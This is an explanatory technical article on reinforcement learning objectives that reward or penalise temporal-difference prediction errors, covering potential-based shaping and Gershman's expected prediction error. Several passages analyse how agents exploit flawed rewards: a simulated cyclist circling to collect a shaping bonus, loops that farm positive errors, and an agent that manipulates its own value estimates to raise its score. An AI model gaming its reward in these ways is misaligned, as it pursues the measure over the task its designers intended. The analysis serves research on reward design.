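# Reinforcement learning objectives that combine expected return with prediction errors

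## Return, value estimates and temporal-difference errors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most agents also learn to predict how much reward lies ahead. The gap between prediction and outcome is called the prediction error, and in the standard design the agent uses it only to correct itself. In another family of designs, which dates back to the early 1990s, the error also counts towards what the agent maximises. Depending on small differences in the formula, these agents seek surprises, avoid them, or pursue only outcomes that are better than predicted.

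### States, rewards and returns

At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. One step later, the agent receives a reward $r_{t+1}$ and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

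The reward expresses the task. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a maze in which every step before the exit earns a reward of −1, so the fastest escape has the highest return. They treat the reward computation as external to the agent, even if it runs inside the same robot, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. Rewards built from prediction errors do not fit this rule easily, since the predictions belong to the agent.

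What the agent maximises is not the next reward but the return, the sum of future rewards with each one discounted for delay:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations of it. The agent may care more about early rewards, the task may have a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, or discounting may only be a way to make learning less noisy. The last interpretation best fits the common practice of evaluating trained agents without discounting.

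The value function is the expected return from a state under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The agent has only an estimate of this function, $\hat V$. The critic is the part of the agent that holds and updates this estimate.

A corridor with two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, followed by an exit, shows the difference. The step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ gives a reward of 0, the step from $s_1$ to the exit gives 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The true value of $s_1$ is 10, and the true value of $s_0$ is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Suppose the agent is still learning and its estimates, $\hat V(s_0) = 3$ and $\hat V(s_1) = 6$, are too low.

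### Learning a guess from a guess

The Monte Carlo method improves the estimates by waiting until the episode ends, adding up the rewards, and moving each estimate towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates an estimate during the episode, using a newer estimate. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home but, after 25 minutes, is stuck in traffic and expects the delay to last another 25. A Monte Carlo learner would wait until the commuter got home before changing the original estimate, while a TD learner would immediately shift it towards 50 minutes, even though that figure is also a guess.

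The quantity behind the shift is the TD error, the reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state, minus the value estimate of the current state:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The update moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way: $\hat V(s_t) \leftarrow \hat V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$. (Neuroscientists have long read the activity of dopamine neurons as a signal much like $\delta$.)

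In the corridor, the step out of $s_0$ gives $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 6 - 3 = 2.4$. The step out of $s_1$ gives $\delta = 10 + 0 - 6 = 4$, because the exit has a value of zero by definition. With $\alpha = 0.5$, repeated passes through the corridor go as follows.

| Pass | $\hat V(s_0)$ before | $\hat V(s_1)$ before | TD error leaving $s_0$ | TD error leaving $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 4 |
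| 2 | 4.2 | 8 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 9 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 1.65 | 0.5 |

The error at $s_0$ rises before it falls because the estimate for $s_1$ improved faster than the estimate for $s_0$, which widened the gap between them. The TD error does not measure how wrong an estimate is. At the start, $\hat V(s_0)$ was 6 too low, but the TD error was only 2.4. If $\hat V(s_1)$ had been 3.33, the TD error at $s_0$ would have been zero, and $\hat V(s_0)$ would still have been 6 too low. Sutton and Barto report that the estimates nonetheless converge on the true values for a fixed policy and suitably small steps, and that in practice TD methods usually converge faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks with randomness.

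Randomness also separates signed from unsigned errors. A signed error is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse; an unsigned error, $|\delta|$ or $\delta^2$, keeps only the size. If the last step of the corridor instead gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, the value of $s_1$ is still 10, but an agent that has learned this value perfectly will see a TD error of +10 or −10 on every visit. The signed error averages zero, as it should once learning is complete, while $|\delta|$ stays at 10 however many times the agent walks the corridor. This error is irreducible, whereas the errors in the table are reducible, meaning that they disappear with learning.

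### Actor and critic

Value estimates alone do not tell an agent what to do. In an actor-critic agent a separate component, the actor, holds the policy, and the critic's TD errors train it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the arrangement to a 1983 system by Barto and colleagues that learned to balance a pole. On each step the actor samples an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the critic computes $\delta$. The critic then corrects its own estimate. The actor adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

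$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_a\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

which makes the chosen action more likely if $\delta$ was positive and less likely if it was negative.

If the agent can also stand still in $s_0$ for no reward, the original value estimates give $\delta = 0.9 \times 3 - 3 = -0.3$ for standing still and $\delta = 2.4$ for walking on, so the actor learns to walk. Here $\delta$ estimates the advantage of an action, which is how much better its expected return is than the policy's average in that state.

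Sutton and Barto describe the actor as working to keep $\delta$ as positive as possible while the critic works to bring it to zero. An actor-critic agent is still pursuing return, because the subtracted term $\hat V(s_t)$ is the same whichever action it takes. Without that term, the two actions would score 5.4 and 2.7, but the difference between them would still be 2.7. Sutton and Barto prove more generally that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected policy update unchanged, and doing so can greatly reduce the update's noise. The other estimate, $\hat V(s_{t+1})$, does depend on the action. If it is wrong, it can mislead the actor and make the agent worse at pursuing return, but the agent's objective stays the same.

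An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that is choosing the actions, including any random moves it makes to explore. An off-policy method learns about one policy from experience that another policy generates. The textbook illustrates the difference with a grid that has a cliff along one side, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Two agents, each making a random move about one time in ten, learn action values $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, an off-policy method, assumes the agent will take the best available action at the next state. It learns the shortest route, along the cliff edge, and its random moves repeatedly send it over the cliff. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the action the agent actually takes next and learns a longer path further from the edge. Sarsa collects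 more reward during training, but Q-learning's values are better for an agent that will eventually stop exploring.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-networks, which replace the table of action values with a neural network, still learn from TD targets, and that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-training algorithm, often estimates advantages from TD errors.

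### Learning signal, loss or reward

A prediction error can enter an agent in three places, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The TD error $\delta$ can be a learning signal, as it is in everything above. Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward signal, which defines the problem, from the reinforcement signal, which directs the changes a learning algorithm makes. In TD methods, the reinforcement signal is $\delta$. Multiplying $\delta$ by a different step size would change how fast the agent learns, or whether it learns at all, but not which policy is best.

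It can be a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible. This is often the same thing in other clothes: Jensen derives the TD update by writing down the squared difference between $\hat V(s_t)$ and its target, $r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$, and following the gradient downhill with respect to $\hat V(s_t)$. Implementations with neural networks usually hold the target constant while they do this, and deep Q-networks compute it from an older copy of the network that stays frozen for many updates. Common actor-critic algorithms, PPO among them, often add the actor's and the critic's objectives into a single loss:

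$$L = L_{\text{actor}} + c\,\big(r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big)^2$$

The gradient of the squared term runs only through the estimate $\hat V(s_t)$. The states and rewards in the term are data already collected, so it does not train the agent to visit states where the error is small, even though the combined objective appears to trade return against prediction error. If the actor and critic share layers of a network, the critic's loss will alter the features the actor uses, and behaviour may change as a side effect. Designers sometimes want this effect. Sutton and Barto describe networks trained to predict, for example, changes in pixels alongside the main task, where the extra losses have in many cases greatly sped up learning without changing the task itself.

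The error can also be used as a reward, in which case the agent plans ahead to find or avoid it. Only this use changes the agent's objective. Suppose the agent in the corridor pays a penalty of four times the unsigned TD error on every step, with its estimates frozen at 3 and 6. Walking to the exit brings a discounted reward of 9 and discounted errors of $2.4 + 0.9 \times 4 = 6$, for a total of $9 - 24 = -15$. Standing still forever produces an error of 0.3 per step, or 3 after discounting, for a total of $-12$, so the agent stays where it is. If the errors from walking to the exit had been used as a loss instead, the agent would have learned that leaving was worth more than it had estimated.

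Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes furthest in using TD errors as reward, proposing an agent whose policy maximises the expected discounted sum of signed TD errors, called expected prediction error, instead of the sum of rewards. Gershman calls an ordinary reward exogenous because its definition refers to no feature of the agent, so it could be applied to any agent. Expected prediction error is endogenous because two agents in the same state with different value estimates would receive different amounts of it. Such a reward is self-referential, since its size depends on the agent's current predictions and changes as the agent learns.

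A designer can use one error in several roles at once. For example, the policy can seek the error while the critic minimises it. If an agent in the original corridor earned the unsigned error as a reward, it would get 4 for the last step on its first pass, then 2, then 1, because each visit moves the critic's estimate closer to the actual outcome. This decline is useful if the goal is to send the agent somewhere new. However, the agent's own learning shrinks the reward that the policy seeks, so a value estimate for that reward will be out of date almost as soon as the agent has formed it.

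### What distinguishes the objectives

Researchers divide rewards into extrinsic ones, which the task sets, and intrinsic ones, which the agent computes from its own predictions or knowledge. Many of the objectives that reward or penalise errors combine the two in a weighted sum:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}_t$$

Prediction errors are usually added to the objective because reward is sparse. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tasks in which almost every state and action earns zero reward, so an agent may act for a very long time before it receives any feedback. An exploration bonus, which is an intrinsic reward for trying what the agent has learned little about, provides a signal in the meantime. The simplest bonus is large for actions the agent has seldom tried and requires no prediction. Prediction errors can serve the same purpose when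 there are too many states to count visits.

The sign of $\beta$ determines whether the agent seeks or avoids prediction errors, but it matters just as much whether those errors are signed. An agent that seeks signed errors prefers good surprises to bad ones, so its preferences remain tied in some way to reward. An agent that seeks unsigned errors values a disaster as much as an equally unexpected windfall, and one that avoids unsigned errors avoids both.

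A TD error concerns future reward, whereas an observation error concerns what the agent will see next. A typical measure of observation error is the squared distance between the predicted observation and the real one, which is never negative and so doesn't indicate whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted. Either kind of prediction can be accurate while the other is wrong. The agent in the corridor may know for certain that $s_1$ follows $s_0$ and still be wrong about the value of both states. If a screen on the corridor wall shows random static, the agent can learn the exact value of every state but will never be able to predict the next frame.

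Finally, a designer can give the agent one policy or two. A single policy sacrifices task performance when it pursues the error, at least until no error remains or someone lowers $\beta$. Off-policy learning can avoid this. Gershman describes a 2020 system by Simmons-Edler and colleagues in which one learner takes the absolute TD error as its reward and controls the agent during training. A second learner uses the same experience but learns from the ordinary task reward, and it controls the agent at test time.

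## Rewarding signed prediction errors when the value estimate is fixed

While the value estimate stays fixed, replacing reward with signed TD errors does not change which policy is best for a given task, even though an agent that predicted everything correctly would receive no reward. The replacement matters only when the agent compares options that have separate value estimates, such as different goals.

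Gershman arrives at the replacement by asking where an agent's goals come from if nobody assigns them. Expected prediction error (EPE), the proposed answer, takes the usual formula for value and puts TD errors in place of the rewards:

$$U^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

A more general version mixes value and EPE, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

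$$\alpha V^\pi(s) + (1-\alpha)\,U^\pi(s)$$

This objective is ordinary value at $\alpha = 1$ and includes only the prediction errors at $\alpha = 0$. Gershman adds the mixture because an agent with perfect estimates has zero EPE but may still prefer policies with higher value. Both formulas assume that $\hat V$ is frozen, or changes slowly, while the errors accumulate. If the critic keeps learning, this assumption fails, and the agent may be able to increase the objective by changing its own expectations. With a frozen critic, the objective has a much simpler form.

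### Why the intermediate estimates cancel

Take two steps, from $s_0$ through $s_1$ to $s_2$, and write out both errors:

$$\delta_0 + \gamma\delta_1 = \big[r_1 + \gamma \hat V(s_1) - \hat V(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[r_2 + \gamma \hat V(s_2) - \hat V(s_1)\big]$$

The estimate for $s_1$ appears twice. It enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign when the agent leaves, and both times the factor in front is $\gamma$. The two terms cancel:

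$$\delta_0 + \gamma\delta_1 = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 \hat V(s_2) - \hat V(s_0)$$

Each further step removes one more estimate in the same way. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After $T$ steps, only the estimates for the two ends of the path remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1} + \gamma^T \hat V(s_T) - \hat V(s_0)$$

If the episode ends at $s_T$, then $\hat V(s_T)$ is zero by definition. If it never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the whole term as long as the estimates are bounded. What remains is the return minus the estimate for the starting state. This holds on every individual path, so it also holds on average:

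$$U^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) - \hat V(s)$$

In the two-state corridor, where the estimates were 3 and 6 and the exit paid 10, the errors were 2.4 and 4. Their discounted sum is $2.4 + 0.9 \times 4 = 6$, which equals the starting state's true value of 9 minus its estimate of 3. The estimate for $s_1$ does not affect this sum. If $\hat V(s_1)$ were 100, the errors would be 87 and −90, and the sum would still be $87 - 0.9 \times 90 = 6$.

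Substituting this result into the mixture gives

$$\alpha V^\pi(s) + (1-\alpha)U^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) - (1-\alpha)\hat V(s)$$

The subtracted term depends on the state the agent starts from but not on what it does next, so every value of $\alpha$ gives the same best policy. An agent that walks through the corridor scores 9 at $\alpha = 1$, 7.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 6 at $\alpha = 0$. An agent that stands still in $s_0$ scores 0, −1.5 and −3, which is 9 less in each case. Gershman describes agents with $\alpha$ near 0 as maximising error until learning has removed most of it, then maximising value. With a frozen estimate, maximising signed error is equivalent to maximising value throughout, so this switch does not occur.

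### The potential-based shaping theorem

The cancellation is an instance of a well-known result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal. Shaping can teach an agent badly unintended behaviour. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the designers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on the part of each lap when it rode towards the goal.

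Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Assign every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for each step

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then also optimal without it, and the reverse. The result has a converse: unless the designer knows something more about the environment, any addition that lacks this form may make a worse policy optimal. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.)

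Now use the frozen value estimate as the potential. The shaped reward becomes

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) = \delta_t$$

which is the TD error itself. An agent that receives $\delta$ instead of $r$ is therefore an agent with an ordinary task reward and a potential-based bonus. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, pointed out this identity a decade before Gershman's proposal, in work on how to train policies.

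The guarantee also covers policies that are not optimal. As Klassen notes, shaping lowers the value of any policy in state $s$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) concludes more generally that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, however inaccurate the potential is. This is why the argument does not depend on the quality of $\hat V$. By contrast, the unsigned penalty that kept the agent in $s_0$ has no potential-based form, because taking the absolute value prevents the cancellation.

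The theorem has conditions, and an agent that pursues TD errors can violate them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates the original theorem, which concerns continuing tasks with discounting, from qualifications that later authors added. Two of these are that the potential must be bounded and that, at the end of an episode, it must be zero or at least not depend on the agent's actions.

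Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that nonzero potentials at terminal states can change which policy the agent prefers. In one example, an agent can end the episode in either of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first gives a shaped reward of $1000\gamma$ and entering the second gives $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. This happens because the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on the final state, which the agent's actions determine.

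TD learning normally meets this condition, since it assigns a value of zero to terminal states, but a time limit can violate it. Suppose training stops the corridor agent after one step, when it has just reached $s_1$. It has collected no reward, but its sum of errors is 2.4, and if $\hat V(s_1)$ were 100 the sum would be 87. An objective that adds up errors over a short window therefore favours states whose value the critic overestimates. The problem shrinks over longer windows because the final potential is discounted more. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 324 steps, which leaves only about 4% of the final potential.

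### A loop without reward

The discount in the objective must also match the discount inside the TD error. For example, suppose an agent can move back and forth forever between two states, with no reward anywhere, $\hat V(s_0) = 0$, $\hat V(s_1) = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The true value of $s_1$ is 0, but the critic is frozen, so its estimate is never corrected.

Moving from $s_0$ to $s_1$ produces an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, and moving back produces $0 + 0 - 10 = -10$. Discounted to the start of the lap, the two errors add up to $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, so any number of laps also adds up to zero. An agent that starts in $s_1$ gets −1.9 for its first lap and −10 in total if it loops forever, which is the true value of 0 minus the estimate of 10. It would get −10 whatever it did, so it has no reason to loop or to avoid looping.

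As Bahrpeyma stresses, individual steps in a loop can still have nonzero shaping rewards. The step into $s_1$ gives a reward of 9. The agent has to plan far enough ahead to count the loss that follows, and weigh that loss correctly. If it discounted future errors by a factor of 0.8 per step while the errors themselves used 0.9, each lap from $s_0$ would be worth $9 - 0.8 \times 10 = 1$ at its start, and looping forever would be worth about 2.8. With no discounting of future errors, each lap would be worth $-1$.

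Rewarding only the positive errors is even worse. The agent would collect 9 on every lap and about 47 in total, in a world that contains no reward. This is the same mistake as in the cyclist example. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus of this type in small grid worlds where an agent with a limited view had to find a gap in a wall or a line of lava. The bonus rewarded getting closer to the goal but did not penalize moving away. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells would earn about 2.0 after discounting, similar to the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents they trained with the bonus learned the task.

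### The same best policy, learned at a different speed

A fixed potential can still change how an agent reaches the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect as changing the initial action values. Suppose one Q-learner starts with action values of zero and receives the frozen TD error as its reward, while another receives the ordinary reward but starts with a value of $\hat V(s)$ for every action in state $s$. If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates. On the first step through the corridor, the learner that starts from zero computes an error of $2.4 + 0 - 0$, and the other computes $0 + 0.9 \times 6 - 3$, which is also 2.4.

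The two learners also behave identically if, like most learners, they choose actions by comparing the values within a state. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence without qualification to neural networks or to policies that depend on the absolute level of the values. Where the equivalence holds, the frozen estimate acts as a first guess that the agent then corrects, and a poor guess slows learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a single distant goal, starting values that are too low can make the search exponentially long, while values that are too high keep it manageable in deterministic environments.

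In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments on the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable path to the goal led to faster learning than no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance brought no detectable speed-up, and agents trained with it died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. The potentials were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they had to be zero, so dying raised the potential. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards for dying and for succeeding add up to the same amount, and an agent that plans well will avoid the lava. Early in training, though, an agent learns about the 0.5 first. A pessimistic frozen critic would have the same effect on an agent rewarded with TD errors, because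 ending an episode produces a positive TD error when the critic's predicted return is lower than the final reward.

### Advantages and generalised advantage estimation

Many standard algorithms already add up discounted TD errors, though they use the total to train the policy rather than to define its goal. The advantage function, already familiar from the actor-critic update, is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

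If the critic holds the true values of the current policy, the expected TD error after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is exactly this advantage. Adding up several errors limits the damage from a wrong estimate for the next state, because it pushes the reliance on the critic further into the future, where discounting weakens it. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed and named, uses a second parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to set how far the sum reaches:

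$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is a single TD error. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum telescopes to the observed return minus $\hat V(s_t)$, which Gershman identifies as an estimate of EPE. The corridor shows the effect of intermediate values of $\lambda$. The true return is 9 for walking to the exit at once and 8.1 for waiting one step in $s_0$ first, a difference of 0.9.

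| $\lambda$ | Walk at once | Wait one step, then walk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.59 | 2.61 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.1 | 0.9 |

Only $\lambda = 1$ recovers the true difference, even with the same wrong estimates of 3 and 6. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the long sum adds no noise. In other environments, it includes the randomness of every reward and transition, and Schulman and colleagues accept some bias to reduce that noise. Any $\lambda$ below 1 produces the mismatch of discounts that made the reward-free loop profitable. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda$ at about 0.89, errors lose a fifth of their weight per step, and GAE would give the move from $s_0$ to $s_1$ an advantage of about 2.8.

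In ordinary training, such mistakes are temporary because the critic keeps learning between rounds, though it is frozen within each round. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) instructs readers to compute all the errors from one fixed copy of the critic. To handle the time-limit problem, the textbook also keeps the final estimate $\gamma^T\hat V(s_T)$ in the sum as a stand-in for the remaining rewards when a stretch of experience stops before the episode ends.

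Training an agent with frozen TD errors as its reward and a new critic would be much the same as training it on the original reward. The new critic would have to learn $V^\pi - \hat V$. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that a critic shifted by the potential in this way produces the same TD errors as an unshifted critic on the original task, so GAE would give the actor the same advantages. In their experiments, the match is only approximate because the training software rescales rewards.

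### Does a mastered goal lose its pull?

Gershman intends EPE to make agents move on from goals they have already achieved. He argues that someone who has solved a maze has no interest in lingering at the exit to relive the victory or in retracing the route, whereas a value-maximising agent would do both if the game allowed it. Once the value estimate is perfect, EPE is zero, and Gershman concludes that the agent will not try to reach states it already knows to be valuable.

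This conclusion is wrong for a single goal and a frozen estimate. Suppose a goal state gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends there, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying there forever has a value of 10, and so does starting in the cell next door, because the agent can step in and stay. Freeze $\hat V$ at these optimal values. Staying in the goal gives an error of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$ on every step. Stepping out gives $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$, and stepping back in gives 0. The discounted sum of errors is therefore −1 for an agent that leaves and returns, and −10 for one that settles in the cell next door. The agent stays in the goal, as a value-maximiser would.

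With perfect value estimates, the best available score is zero and every alternative is negative. Ng and colleagues recommended potentials close to the optimal value function for a related reason. If the potential equals that function, the optimal value of every state becomes zero, and they thought the agent would then only have to learn the nonzero action values. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) quotes this remark but argues that an agent cannot know in advance which action values are zero, and that the real benefit is in credit assignment, working out which action deserves credit for a later reward. With this potential, the expected reward for a single step already shows whether the action was a mistake. The agent has more reason to stick to the familiar route, since every departure from it immediately brings a negative expected reward.

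A mastered goal becomes less attractive than an alternative only if the alternative scores above zero, which requires subtracting a different estimate from each option. Gershman's notation allows this because it indexes the estimate by both goal and policy. If the agent subtracts a separate estimate for each candidate policy, the subtracted term no longer cancels when policies are compared, and the shaping theorem does not apply. The same is true if the agent chooses between goals, each with its own reward function and critic.

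### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

Gershman's second use of EPE is to choose between goals. At the upper level, the agent picks a goal state, which sets a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 for everything else. At the lower level, it learns a policy for that goal. Both levels use EPE as the objective, possibly with a different $\alpha$, and the agent already computes the necessary TD errors in order to learn.

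Suppose there are three possible goals, reaching any of them ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is again 0.9. The first goal is two steps away and familiar, so its value and estimate are both 0.9. The second is behind a door that never opens, so its value and estimate are both 0. The third is eight steps away. The agent's current policy reaches it reliably, so its value is about 0.48, but the critic's estimate is still 0.1. An agent that picked goals by value would choose the first every time. The EPE scores are 0, 0 and 0.38, so an agent that picks goals by EPE chooses the third. Once the critic's estimate matches that goal's value, it will also score 0. Gershman's agent therefore passes over goals that are too easy or too hard and gradually covers more of what it could achieve.

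On the lower level, the equivalence with value maximisation is an advantage. After the agent chooses a goal for its expected surprises, it takes the most efficient route there without lingering to collect more surprises. Gershman borrows the term conditional rationality for this combination of self-chosen ends and efficient means. Separating the levels also lets the agent plan in a smaller space once it has a goal, although it may persist too long with a bad goal.

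The weight $\alpha$ now matters. Let goal A have a true value of 10 and an estimate of 10, and let goal B have a true value of 8 and an estimate of 4. Their scores are

$$\text{A: } 10 - (1-\alpha)\times 10 = 10\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 8 - (1-\alpha)\times 4 = 4 + 4\alpha$$

B wins whenever $\alpha$ is below 2/3, even though A is the better goal. Its lead lasts only while the critic underrates it. As the estimate for B rises, the agent needs a smaller and smaller $\alpha$ to go on preferring it:

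| Estimate for B | B wins if $\alpha$ is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 |
| 8 | never |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the agent would pursue B until B's estimated value reached 6 and then go back to A, leaving B undervalued by 2. At $\alpha = 0$, it would continue pursuing B until the estimate was correct. Both goals would then score zero, and the agent would have no preference between them despite their difference in value.

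The objective penalizes goals whose value is overestimated. If a third goal, C, has a true value of 12 and an estimate of 15, it is the best of the three, but at $\alpha = 0$ it scores −3 because its return would fall short of the estimate by 3 on average. C scores highest only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.64. Below that, the agent chooses a worse goal, and if it never pursues C, it gets no experience that could correct the estimate.

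These comparisons assume that the true values are known, but an agent does not know them. If it knew that B was worth 8, it could replace the estimate of 4. Computing EPE from the critic alone would subtract the estimate from itself and give zero for every goal. The agent therefore needs another way to predict its errors, perhaps a second learner trained on the surprises from earlier attempts at similar goals. Gershman recognises that choosing goals requires anticipating which of them will bring positive errors, but does not specify such a predictor, and describes EPE as not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. Gershman leaves to future experiments whether EPE can cope with very large sets of goals and which values of $\alpha$ would work well. The most similar tested method, from *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025), uses the agent's own value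 estimate as a shaping potential, but it updates the estimate throughout training and works on one task at a time.

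## When the agent can move its own expectations

In an ordinary agent the critic keeps learning, and it learns from the same errors that expected prediction error counts as reward. Once the estimate changes while the errors accumulate, the intermediate terms stop cancelling exactly. Write $\hat V_t$ for the estimate that the agent holds at step $t$:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V_t(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_t(s_t)$$

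Each state on the path still appears twice in the discounted sum, but in two versions. On arriving in $s_1$ the agent gains $\gamma\hat V_0(s_1)$, and on leaving it loses $\gamma\hat V_1(s_1)$. Collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1} + \gamma^T\hat V_{T-1}(s_T) - \hat V_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\hat V_{t-1}(s_t) - \hat V_t(s_t)\big]$$

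The last sum is new, and it grows whenever the agent lowers its estimate of a state's value between arriving there and leaving. The prediction error on arrival adds the higher estimate, but the one on leaving subtracts only the lower estimate. Raising the estimate in the same interval shrinks the sum.

In the reward-free loop between $s_0$ and $s_1$, with frozen estimates of 0 and 10, the −10 on leaving $s_1$ offset the 9 on entering it. Suppose the agent now forgets the value of $s_1$ while it is there, so that its estimate drops to 0, and remembers it after returning to $s_0$. The step in still gives 9, but the step back gives $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$. Every lap therefore earns 9, as it did for the agent that collected only positive errors. Remembering the value does not change the sum, because the sum includes only changes to the estimate of the state the agent currently occupies.

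This kind of forgetting cannot happen when the critic stores its estimates in a table. After each step, TD learning changes only the estimate of the state the agent has just left, so the new sum is zero unless the agent stays where it is. But an agent that stays can still improve its score by delaying a reward. Suppose the critic values the current state at 10, and the agent can either wait for no reward or end the episode and collect 2. If the critic is frozen, collecting scores $2 - 10 = -8$ and waiting forever scores −10, so the agent collects at once. If the critic learns with $\alpha = 0.5$, each step of waiting lowers the estimate by 5%, and waiting forever scores about −6.9. The best plan is to wait 16 steps before collecting, because the estimate has then fallen to about 4.4 and the reward falls less far short of it.

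In a neural network, a prediction may not change in proportion to its error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that are usually both called the TD error. The explicit TD error is the target minus the prediction, as in the formula above. The implicit TD error is the change in the prediction after the update, divided by the step size. The two are equal when predictions are stored in a table. In a linear model trained on one example at a time, the implicit error is the explicit error multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector, so features of length 2 make it four times as large. This relation no longer holds with batches of examples or nonlinear layers. In tests on a pendulum-balancing task and the Atari game Breakout, the gap between the two errors widened with more complex networks and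 narrowed as learning converged.

The distinction between explicit and implicit errors matters for an agent that maximises its errors. Explicit errors do not determine how much a deep critic's estimates will change, and an update for one state can shift the estimate of the next state before the agent leaves it. Rewarding implicit errors would be no safer, since an agent could then earn reward from larger features as well as from real surprises.

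### Potentials that change over time

The leftover sum disappears if the agent uses the same number on arriving in a state and on leaving it. This is the condition that Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, set for shaping with a potential that changes during learning:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

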